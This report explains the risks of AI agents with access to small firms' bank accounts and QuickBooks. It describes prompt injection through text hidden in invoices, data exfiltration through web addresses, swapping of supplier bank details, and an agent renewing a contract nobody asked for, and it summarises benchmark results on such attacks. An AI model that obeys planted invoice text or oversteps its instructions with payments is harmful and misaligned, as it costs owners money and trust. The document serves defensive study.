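# AI agents with access to bank accounts and accounting software: security risks and practical limits for small operators

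## How AI agents connect to bank accounts and accounting software

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. With access to a business's bank account or accounting program, it can read balances, sort transactions, prepare invoices and, in some services, send money. This access can also lead to stolen money, leaked customer data or false entries in the books. Small operators (sole traders, small firms and small bookkeeping practices) have no dedicated security staff, so the owner usually decides what an agent may access. How much can go wrong depends first on how the agent connects and who holds the credentials.

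Such access became an ordinary product in 2026. On 13 May, according to Scripps AI Enablement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude for Small Business. It links Claude to the accounting program QuickBooks, PayPal and common office software, and includes 15 ready-made workflows for tasks such as closing the month's books and chasing unpaid invoices. The owner approves the work before anything "sends, posts, or pays", but can also let a workflow run from start to finish. Two days later, OpenAI let Pro subscribers in the United States link their bank accounts to ChatGPT (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). The link runs through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps at the customer's request, and covered more than 12,000 financial institutions at launch. Pro then cost $200 a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank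 account*. By November, OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* listed the feature as available to free users in the United States too.

The running example is an invented design business with five people and $60,000 in its operating account. Suppliers email their invoices to a shared inbox, the business keeps its books in QuickBooks or Xero, and one owner approves payments.

### The agent's loop

When an owner asks an agent to enter this week's supplier invoices, the program that runs the model sends it the request along with a list of tools and a short description of each. The model responds with the name of a tool and the details to fill in, for instance to search the inbox for new invoices. The program runs that tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then picks the next step, perhaps looking up the supplier or creating a bill, and this repeats until the model gives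 a final answer instead of another tool call. CData's *MCP Server for QuickBooks Online*, a software vendor's manual, describes the same sequence for Claude, which reads the tool descriptions and then composes the query, so the user doesn't have to write code.

One request from the owner can therefore set off many actions, and the owner may check few of them. The agent also reads the supplier invoices as text alongside the owner's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows text planted in a document as if its user had written it.

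### Ledger, bank feed and payment service

"Access to the accounts" can mean access to three different systems. The ledger is the firm's record of what it earned, spent, owns and owes. A bank feed copies transactions from the bank into the accounting program so that someone can match them against the ledger. A payment service, such as the bank's transfer page or PayPal, carries out instructions to move money.

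Changing a ledger entry does not by itself move money, though the tools' names can suggest that it does. Intuit, the company behind QuickBooks, publishes a connector (software that lets an agent use another service) with 144 tools. Glama's *QuickBooks Online MCP Server* lists `create_bill_payment`, `create_transfer` and `create_deposit` among them, all of which write records. If an agent calls `create_bill_payment` for a $4,000 printing bill, QuickBooks will show the bill as paid, but the money will still be in the bank account and the printing company will not have received it. The error may go unnoticed until someone compares the books with the bank feed.

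The separation isn't complete. Anthropic lists refunds among the tasks that PayPal handles inside Claude, and refunds send money out. A false entry can also cost the owner money later if they pay a bill because of it.

### From the consent screen to the access token

Most connections use an access token, a digital key that the service issues so that software can act on an account without the user handing over a password. QuickBooks follows a common standard for this called OAuth 2.0, and Intuit's *Authorization FAQ* describes the procedure.

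1. The developer of an app registers it with Intuit and receives a client ID and a client secret, in effect the app's own username and password.
2. The owner of the design firm presses "Connect to QuickBooks" in the app. The app sends the owner's browser to Intuit, with a request that names the app, a return address and the access it wants.
3. The owner signs in on Intuit's page, so the app never receives the password. Intuit then asks whether the app may have access to the firm's data.
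4. If the owner agrees, Intuit sends the app an authorization code, which works once. If the owner refuses, Intuit returns an error and the app gets nothing.
5. The app sends the code back to Intuit and receives the access token, which it presents with every later request.

The access in step 2 is the scope, meaning the data and actions that the token permits. Intuit's example, `com.intuit.quickbooks.accounting`, is a single scope that lets the app look up data and perform operations through the accounting interface. Scopes can be narrower. The sample settings in *Xero MCP Server* list separate scopes for invoices, contacts and settings. To get a different scope later, an app must send the owner through the consent screen again.

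An access token for QuickBooks lasts one hour. The app also receives a refresh token, which it can use only to get new access tokens. The refresh token expires after 100 days without use, but each use restarts the 100 days, up to a maximum of five years. If the design firm's agent opens the books once a month, a single approval on the consent screen can remain valid for five years unless someone revokes it. Intuit changes the refresh token's value roughly every 24 hours, and the old value stops working when the app receives the new one. This shortens the useful life of an old copy, such as one left in a backup, but doesn't help much against a thief who can read the current value.

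### Four ways to connect

In the crudest method, which uses no token, the owner gives the agent a banking username and password, and the agent signs in through a browser and uses the bank's website as a person would. The agent, or the company that runs it, then holds the complete credential. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that the bank's systems cannot tell the agent from the customer, and that the agent has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. If the design firm's owner wanted the agent only to check the balance, the password could not impose that limit. The owner can end the access by changing the password, which also locks out anyone else who uses it, and the bank can block the agent if it detects one.

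In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab each said that they do not let outside agents log in with customers' credentials. Wells Fargo permits agents from 24 November, but at the customer's own risk. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) describes JPMorgan's block as one for retail customers, whereas Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* also covers its online service for businesses. The restrictions are precautionary so far, as Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the agents in question.

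An aggregator such as Plaid connects the bank to the app. The customer picks a bank, signs in and chooses which accounts to share, and the app receives the data through Plaid without holding the bank password. The app or its platform holds an access token instead. Replit, a platform for building software, stores a Plaid token for each person who links an account. ChatGPT can use its link to see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Javelin Strategy analyst Dylan Lerner distinguishes such data from usernames, passwords and account numbers, but says it raises questions about what the model retains. For the design firm, the main danger of this kind of connection is a leak of its client and supplier history, since the agent cannot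 use the link to send the $60,000 anywhere.

Customers can cut an aggregator link in the connected app and often at the bank. In September 2026, Chase began rolling out a page in its mobile app where customers can see connected apps, limit how long each keeps its access, and unlink them. Data the agent has already read can remain after the link is cut. OpenAI deletes synced account data within 30 days of disconnection, but figures in past conversations stay until the user deletes those conversations.

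With a hosted connector, the software that links the agent to the service runs on a company's servers, and the owner installs nothing. The QuickBooks connector for Claude runs at an Intuit address, according to PromptArmor's *Intuit QuickBooks Connector Risk*. The owner finds it in Claude's menu, presses "Connect" and signs in with an Intuit account. Anthropic keeps the resulting token in its own encrypted storage and deletes it when the owner disconnects. The owner can also revoke access in the outside service's settings, which is useful if the problem is with the Claude account.

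The login used and the scopes requested are both worth checking before setting up a hosted connector. Anthropic explains that Claude inherits the permissions of whoever signs in, so at the design firm a connection through the owner's login reaches everything the owner can reach, and one through an assistant's restricted login reaches less. Claude requests the scopes that the connector lists as necessary. If the connector lists none, Claude requests whatever scopes the service's authorization server publishes, which Anthropic says may be broader than the connector needs. A connector's tools can also change. Anthropic's *Intuit QuickBooks*, the connector's page in the Claude directory, now lists tools that create, update and delete invoices, with a warning that Anthropic cannot verify that developers' tools won't change. Under the procedure described above, a new tool that fits within the scope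 already granted would not require a new consent screen.

The remaining route runs the connector on the owner's computer. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many connectors, including hosted ones, use to present their tools to an agent. The program that presents the tools is called an MCP server. Intuit released an early version of its local QuickBooks server in December 2025 that worked only with practice data. The current instructions also cover a firm's real books, but the setup requires a developer's skills. Intuit offers no simple personal key, so even an owner who only wants to read the firm's own records must register an app. For real data, Intuit also refuses a return address on the owner's machine, and the usual workaround is to open a temporary public web address that forwards to it.

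After this setup, the client secret and refresh token are stored in a plain settings file called `.env`. Only the owner is responsible for protecting it. Any person or program that can read the file can copy them, which may include the agent if it has permission to open files on the same computer. Any copies will keep working after the owner deletes the file, until the owner revokes the app's access at Intuit or the token expires.

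### Read-only, draft-only and write access

Read-only access lets an agent view records but not change them or move money. Draft-only access lets it prepare an entry or a payment that takes effect only after a person releases it. Write access lets it create, change or delete records with immediate effect.

Some limits on an agent are enforced by the service itself. Charles Schwab, for example, plans to let outside agents read balances through MCP without moving money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies, since nothing in MCP makes a connection read-only. A limit of this kind applies to anyone who holds the token. Other limits exist only in the software between the model and the service. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, for instance, the account's owner can set a tool to "Always allow",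 "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Intuit's local server has three switches that hide the tools for creating, updating and deleting, and setting only `QUICKBOOKS_DISABLE_WRITE` leaves the updating and deleting tools in place. These settings constrain the agent as long as it has no other way to reach the service, but they don't restrict the token, so a thief who copies it from the settings file can ignore them.

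### Two meanings of "sandbox"

One of the two unrelated safeguards that developers call a "sandbox" is a test company, a practice set of books with invented data. Intuit supplies these to registered developers. Xero has a Demo Company whose data users can reset at any time, according to *Xero MCP Server*, almc.es' copy of Xero's instructions. Plaid provides sample banks with sample logins, which Replit's *Plaid connector* recommends for trying out an app before it touches real accounts.

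The other is an isolated environment, meaning a restricted computer, account or container that limits which files and websites an agent can reach. Neither replaces the other. The line `QUICKBOOKS_ENVIRONMENT=sandbox` in the local server's settings connects the agent to a test company, but the server still runs as an ordinary program on the owner's laptop, next to the firm's client files and saved passwords. An agent in an isolated environment can still delete the design firm's real invoices if its token gives access to the real books.

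## How an agent with financial access can cause loss, and what each limit prevents

Suppose the design firm connects one agent to its supplier inbox, its QuickBooks ledger and a service that can pay bills from the $60,000 operating account. The firm can then lose money, data or accurate records in five ways, two of which don't involve an attacker.

### Five routes to a loss

In a prompt injection attack, a fraudster might email the shared inbox an invoice that includes text meant for the agent, perhaps in white type on a white page. The agent opens the invoice because the owner asked it to enter the week's bills. If the model follows the planted text, the fraudster in effect chooses the agent's next tool call, which could pay the invoice at once or put a new bank account on a real supplier's record.

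The text of an attack can look like ordinary correspondence rather than a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as closer to social engineering, and its example reads like a colleague's follow-up about a staff restructuring. Filters on incoming text usually miss such messages, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. An agent that handles invoices also can't ignore every request it reads and still do its job, because each invoice is a request to send money to a stated account.

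A data leak can begin with the same email, but it can also happen while the agent is doing legitimate work. When filling in the trade references on a supplier's credit form, the agent may list clients' names and what each one owes, since it can see the ledger. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, distinguish access to a fact from permission to send it to a particular recipient for a particular purpose. Ordinary tool permissions control whether the agent may send an email, but not which facts it may include.

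An agent can cause loss by mistake, with no outsider involved. It might read $450.00 on a blurred scan as $45,000 and pay it, or pay the same bill twice because the supplier sent a reminder. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, that an agent can decide correctly and still produce a wrong payment, for example by converting units incorrectly.

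An agent can also exceed its instructions with a payment that passes every check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. At the design firm, this could be a $480 software licence, which a $500 cap would not stop.

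A thief who steals the agent's access token can use it without the agent. Malware on the owner's laptop can copy the token from the local server's settings file, and the thief can then call QuickBooks directly and do whatever the token's scope permits. Switching off the agent doesn't block the stolen token. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, and the owner has to do both, because a token may stay valid after the task ends and revoking it does not halt work already under way.

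Mao and colleagues instead sort the threats into five dimensions, which they derive from 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports. Agent integrity covers corruption of the agent's decisions, including by the planted invoice. Transaction authorization covers the limits and checks on the agent's payments, and so includes the misread amount, the unwanted licence and the stolen token. Inter-agent trust would matter to the design firm if its agent negotiated with a supplier's agent. Market manipulation is mainly a concern for traders. Regulatory compliance includes audit trails and liability for losses an agent causes.

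The survey also describes 12 attack paths in which a failure in one layer causes harm in another. It ranks four as the most immediate, and all four could affect a small firm: planted text triggers a payment, a tool supplies false data that leads to a bad decision, a tool alters the payment details after a sound decision, or a plugin with a hidden backdoor changes transactions. Another path leads from planted text to the agent's signing key. Most of the rest involve markets and escrow. For example, colluding evaluators release escrowed money, or small distortions of a price feed add up over weeks. Mao and colleagues call two of the 12 speculative, including one in which a backdoored model defeats a spending check.

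The survey mainly covers blockchain and programmatic payments by agents that don't need approval for each transaction. It describes ordinary payment systems, which have different rules for reversing payments, as underexplored. The design firm's owner approves payments, but the firm falls within the survey's main scope when the owner lets a workflow run unattended.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

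Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

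The software around a model labels each passage as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much these labels affect how the model represents text. They put identical text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal states. When they put text written in a user's style under a tool label, the classifier still mostly identified it as user text. In 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent, the success rate was 2% where this confusion between tool and user text was lowest and 70% where it was highest. An agent can therefore give an invoice written in the owner's style some of the authority it gives the owner.

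Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the problem a mathematical form. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 even the ideal observer errs 1% of the time, and only at 1 does the error vanish. For single words the overlap is certain, because "pay" has the same initial representation in the owner's request and in an invoice. For the later states, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. The measurements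 by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible. The theorem rules out perfect protection inside such a model, and tells us nothing about how often a given model will fail. It also doesn't apply where a separate program decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

Better training clearly helps. OpenAI reports that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. But in December 2025 the company also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences, finds partial reductions in risk, measured on different agents with different attacks. It attributes the remaining risk to the shared context, which a better system prompt cannot remove.

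An attacker can keep sending malicious invoices at almost no cost, so even an agent that is rarely fooled may eventually be fooled. If each invoice had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 100 invoices would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Users can check for this combination without knowing how likely an attack is to succeed. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and he advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three capabilities.

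The design firm's agent has all three: it can read the private ledger, it receives email from strangers, and it can send email. An email tool that both reads and sends provides all three by itself, since the inbox holds old confidential messages and new ones from strangers.

Willison considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest to remove, but disabling "send" is not enough. Any tool that opens a web address can send data out in the address itself. In the product flaws collected in Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, data also leaked through externally loaded images and through a website that the product trusted. If the design firm's accounting program emails invoices, the agent could also leak data by writing it in the memo line.

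The trifecta concerns theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions, including payments. It defines three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the actions or another reliable check must validate them. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

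Applied strictly, the rule covers more than payments at the design firm. Entering a bill changes the ledger, so an agent that reads supplier invoices and posts them unattended has all three properties even if it can't access the bank account. The firm can limit the agent to A and B by letting it read the invoices and the ledger but only prepare drafts for the owner to release. It could instead limit the agent to A and C by giving it the invoices and a test company in place of the real ledger, which is useful for a trial but doesn't keep the firm's books up to date.

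An agent limited to B and C would post and pay from information the owner typed, and would never open a supplier's email. This is harder to arrange than it looks, because the firm's records already contain text written by strangers. A bank feed includes the reference lines that payers typed, and old bills include their suppliers' descriptions. Mao and colleagues list blockchain transaction memos as places where attackers can plant instructions, and a bank reference could work the same way.

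Meta allows an agent to start a new session between tasks. One session could extract the supplier, amount, date and invoice number from an invoice, and a second session with access to the ledger would receive only those four fields. If ordinary software checks the fields and rejects free text, instructions planted in the invoice could not reach the second session, but the amount could still be false.

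Meta says the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The misread $45,000 and the unwanted licence could both occur with no untrusted input, and a thief with the token does not need to run the agent. The rule addresses injection and the leaks it causes, but does not prevent most other kinds of loss.

### Leaks through read-only access and delayed payments

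An agent with read-only access to the bank and the ledger can still pass on what it reads. Dongol (2026) proves this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* for a small model agent that summarises an email. The agent looks up the user's account number, reads the email and shows a summary. It also has a tool that can open web pages, which the task doesn't require. An attacker sends an email instructing the agent to open a web address containing the account number, then reads the number from the web server's log.

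Dongol defines a leak by comparing the agent with a twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is anything the attacker can learn from the real agent but not from the twin. In the example, withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email prevents the leak. More generally, if each injection amounts to a single call, an operator can make any plan secure in this sense by withdrawing every tool that planted text could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and keeping those tools withdrawn for the rest of the run. Withdrawing them after the agent reads the email but before it looks up a secret is too late, because the agent may already hold other private data from earlier work.

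The proof covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. It doesn't cover the loop described earlier, in which the model picks each step as it goes. Fixing limits before reading untrusted material is still a sensible guide for the design firm. The owner should disconnect web access and outgoing email before the agent opens the first supplier invoice, and reconnect them only in a new session.

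Leaked data can cost money later. Someone who knows that the firm owes its printing company $4,000 on a particular invoice can send a convincing reminder with a different account number.

A more direct version changes the supplier's record. Suppose the agent cannot pay but can edit suppliers, and on Monday a planted instruction makes it replace the printing company's bank details with the fraudster's. On Friday the owner approves the genuine $4,000 bill. The name, amount and invoice number are all correct, but the payment service sends the money to the account on file, which is now the fraudster's. Dongol describes a similar case, in which the injection makes no outgoing call but overwrites a value that the legitimate plan later sends. Permission to change bank details should therefore have the same limits as permission to pay, and the owner should confirm any change by calling a number that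 the firm already had.

Approvals also need to be specific. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the use of the sending tool, and an injected message uses up that approval before the intended one goes out. If the user approves the exact contents, only those contents can be sent. Approval for a payment should therefore be limited to a specific amount and destination account number. This helps only if the owner checks the account number against a source that the agent could not edit.

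### The most money that can leave

The worst-case loss is the most money that can leave before someone notices and stops it. It has a simple upper bound:

worst-case loss ≤ the smaller of M and c × d

M is the money the agent or thief can reach, c is the daily cap and d is the number of days until detection. M includes any overdraft, automatic top-ups and customer payments that arrive before detection. Without a cap, the most that can be lost is M.

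| Arrangement at the design firm | Money reachable | Cap × days | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating account, no cap | $60,000 | No limit | $60,000 |
| Operating account, $500 daily cap, weekly review | $60,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Card holding $1,000, no top-up | $1,000 | No limit | $1,000 |

Small changes in the set-up can raise these figures. A $10,000 overdraft brings the first figure to $70,000. If the card refills automatically from the operating account, the agent can again reach the $60,000, plus whatever is on the card. The $3,500 figure is based on seven daily allowances, but a review every Monday at noon spans eight calendar dates, so a cap that resets at midnight could let $4,000 through. If there are two payment routes with separate caps, the caps add together. The period d runs until the owner has blocked the payments, which may be a day or two after the owner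 first suspects a problem.

The review has to use the bank's own record, because an agent that can write to the ledger can make a false payment look like an ordinary bill, either by mistake or under an attacker's influence. A summary by the same agent may repeat the false entry.

OpenAI uses a broader concept for the same purpose, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential result an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. It includes harm that the formula leaves out. A daily cap does not limit the harm from a leaked client list, and a refund cannot undo it. False records can lead to a wrong tax return or hours of corrections. A contract that the agent renews may commit the firm to years of payments. The formula also leaves out the $4,000 sent to the altered account, because the owner released that payment and the agent's cap never applied to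 it.

### Where to enforce a limit

How reliably a cap limits losses depends on where the firm sets it. A cap at the bank or service protects best, followed by one in the connector, then the agent application, then the prompt.

| Where the limit sits | Example | Against a misled or mistaken agent | Against a thief with the access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or service | $500 daily cap, or a read-only scope | Holds | Holds |
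| Connector | Local server that hides its delete tools | Holds unless the agent has another way in | Fails if the token works directly at the service |
| Agent application | "Needs approval" on each payment | Depends on what the owner checks | Fails |
| Prompt | "Never pay a new supplier" | May fail | Fails |

A $500 limit enforced by the bank holds whatever text the model has read, and it works equally against a planted instruction, a misplaced decimal point and a thief. OpenAI therefore recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It compares this to customer service, where companies expect some callers to fool their staff, so their systems cap refunds. Mao and colleagues advise keeping the model that makes decisions separate from the keys that authorise payments.

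The agent must also be unable to change the limit. If it signs in to the bank's website with the owner's password, it may be able to raise the cap on the settings page. An agent that can edit files on the laptop could change a local connector's switches.

A list of permitted tools, which Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends, would exclude any tool added to a connector later, whereas a list of blocked tools would let it through. The approval step in the agent application depends on the owner paying attention, and Google Cloud names overly trusting users as its main risk.

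Written rules can reduce leaks of private data, but not reliably. Dong and colleagues gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations invented personal profiles and a memo that, in most runs, falsely claimed a form required the details. With no privacy rule in the prompt, the models copied protected details into the form in 20 of 30 sessions. With the strictest rule, which put the privacy policy above any such memo, they still did so in 8 of 30. All eight cases came from the three Claude configurations, and none from the two DeepSeek ones. The test was small and sent nothing to an outside recipient, but a written rule is a poor choice as the only limit because it may work with one model and not with another.

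Outer limits are too coarse to catch some mistakes, however. The bank can't know that nobody wanted the $480 licence, and a read-only scope doesn't control which client's details go into a letter. Those decisions need an approval step or a well-instructed model. OpenAI sees a role for such advisory checks as long as they are never the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

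Every limit also prevents some useful work. If the firm blocks outgoing email, the agent can't answer the supplier whose invoice it has just read. With a $500 cap, the agent can't pay the $4,000 printing bill, so the owner has to. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every call would pass the security test, so users need to check separately whether the agent can still finish its task. OpenAI warns that too much friction pushes people towards less controlled alternatives, which for a small firm could mean giving the agent the bank password.

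More frequent checks can restore some of that usefulness. A $2,000 daily cap with a daily review lets the agent pay larger bills and limits the loss to about $2,000, compared with $3,500 for a $500 daily cap with a weekly review. However, someone must check the bank account every day, including weekends if payments can leave then.

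## Experiments: attacks on simulated banking agents and tests of defences

Researchers plant instructions in simulated banking tasks and measure how often agents follow them. In a 2025 test, attacks on most models succeeded about 20% of the time. By September 2026, the lowest published success rate was 0.1% per attempt, on a different set of attacks. Attacks on other recent models succeeded much more often. A firm's risk also depends on how many malicious documents it receives and what its agent can do.

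### AgentDojo's banking tasks

Much of this work builds on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard tool of the field. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in four settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. The banking setting has 11 tools, 16 user tasks (such as handling a transaction or summarising a statement) and 9 attacker goals.

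In each trial, the agent receives an ordinary request from its user. The test program hides an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns, much as a fraudster would hide text in an invoice. The program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's instruction.

AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
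- Utility under attack is the share of attacked trials in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

The first two show whether the agent is still useful, which a low success rate alone does not.

AgentDojo presents its 16 banking tasks as a sample of realistic requests, not as a complete test. It also covers only leaks in which the attacker obtains data from a source they already control, for instance by having the agent forward a security code from an email.

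### Leaks of personal data from a banking agent

Alizadeh and colleagues extended the attack to any data the agent had seen while doing its task. They created a fictitious bank customer and planted instructions to email some of the customer's data to an outside address. One version targeted personal details such as the balance and address, one the password alone, and two the password along with one or two other details. They tested all four on six models across the 16 AgentDojo tasks.

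Most models leaked something in about 20% of trials, and Llama-4 (17B) did so in 40%. The attacks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models.

The models were much less likely to disclose passwords than other data. The password-only attack failed on every model except Llama-4. But when an attack targeted several items, a model would often refuse to give the password and disclose the rest in the same reply. An attack that didn't mention a password succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the difference. This is a problem for the design firm, whose most sensitive records are client names, balances and unpaid invoices, which are less obviously secret than a password.

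Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often when the planted text correctly named both the user and the model (16.8%) than when it used generic names (12.7%). Wrong names were slightly less effective than generic ones, with a success rate of 11.1%. A fraudster can usually find the name of a small firm's owner on its website, though not which AI product the firm uses.

The researchers then added 32 banking tasks, for a total of 48, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded more often when the user had asked for account information or profile changes than for a transfer. A request to look up private data resembles the attacker's own request, which may make the planted text seem like part of the task. An agent that only answers questions about the accounts is therefore not necessarily harder to fool.

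### FinVault: attacks that change the records

AgentDojo's banking tasks are ones a bank's customer would do. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do a financial company's own work, such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims, checking transfers and accepting merchants. Its 31 scenarios are built from real regulatory cases. Each has a database that the agent can change, along with permission checks and an audit log, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent takes a prohibited action, not if it merely writes something improper.

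The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses. About 35% involve breaches of compliance rules and 28% fraudulent approvals. The rest involve bypassed permissions, leaked information and evasion of the audit log. Yang and colleagues attacked each weakness in eight ways, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms. Two of the methods were prompt injections, meant to override the agent's instructions or insert false structured data. Four were jailbreaks, which used role play, hypothetical scenarios, gradual persuasion or encoded text. The last two, impersonating an authority and appealing to emotion, are also used in ordinary fraud.

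The results for six of the ten models show how widely they differed.

| Model | All attacks | Payment scenarios | Weaknesses exploited by at least one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

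The last column matters more to a firm facing a persistent attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93% of individual attacks, but at least one of the eight methods worked on about a quarter of the weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that the Claude models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, while other models went ahead. Role play worked better than encoded text against most models, so a filter that looks for strange characters would miss many of the more effective attacks.

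FinVault also tested three guard models, which are separate models that read a request and flag it if it looks malicious. LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the legitimate requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged fewer legitimate requests (12%) but caught only 22% of the attacks. LLaMA Guard 3 did worse than chance, flagging 44% of the legitimate requests and 37% of the attacks.

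The FinVault attacks came in messages from the agent's user, whereas the design firm's fraudster hides text in an invoice. They therefore more closely resemble attacks on a firm that lets customers chat with an agent that can issue refunds. For the supplier inbox, FinVault mainly shows that a model's general safety training doesn't reliably carry over to financial rules.

### Models from the second half of 2026

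The most useful recent figures come from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several AI developers. In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan then turned successful attacks into a benchmark that it runs on new models. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It covers coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen, and the attackers' goals include unintended payments.

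The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts. The July figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Version of the test | Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
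| July 2026 | Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

Opus 5 appears twice, and its rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it also let Anthropic's safety filters route some requests to an older model. Because a rate depends on both the model and the test, comparisons are safest within one version.

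Within a version of the test, developers have made uneven progress. Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was less than half that of Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5's 20.8%. In September, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%. These comparisons come from Anthropic's own document, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against prompt injection, but the other models may have had such defences.

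In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The higher range is the relevant one for an agent that reads invoices.

An agent that works through the bank's website is probably easier to hijack than one that uses a connector. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 when it controlled a computer through the screen, and a 0.0% chance when it used tools. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

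Attack success rates have fallen in browsers too. VentureBeat put the success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent at about 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. In a later set of 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards.

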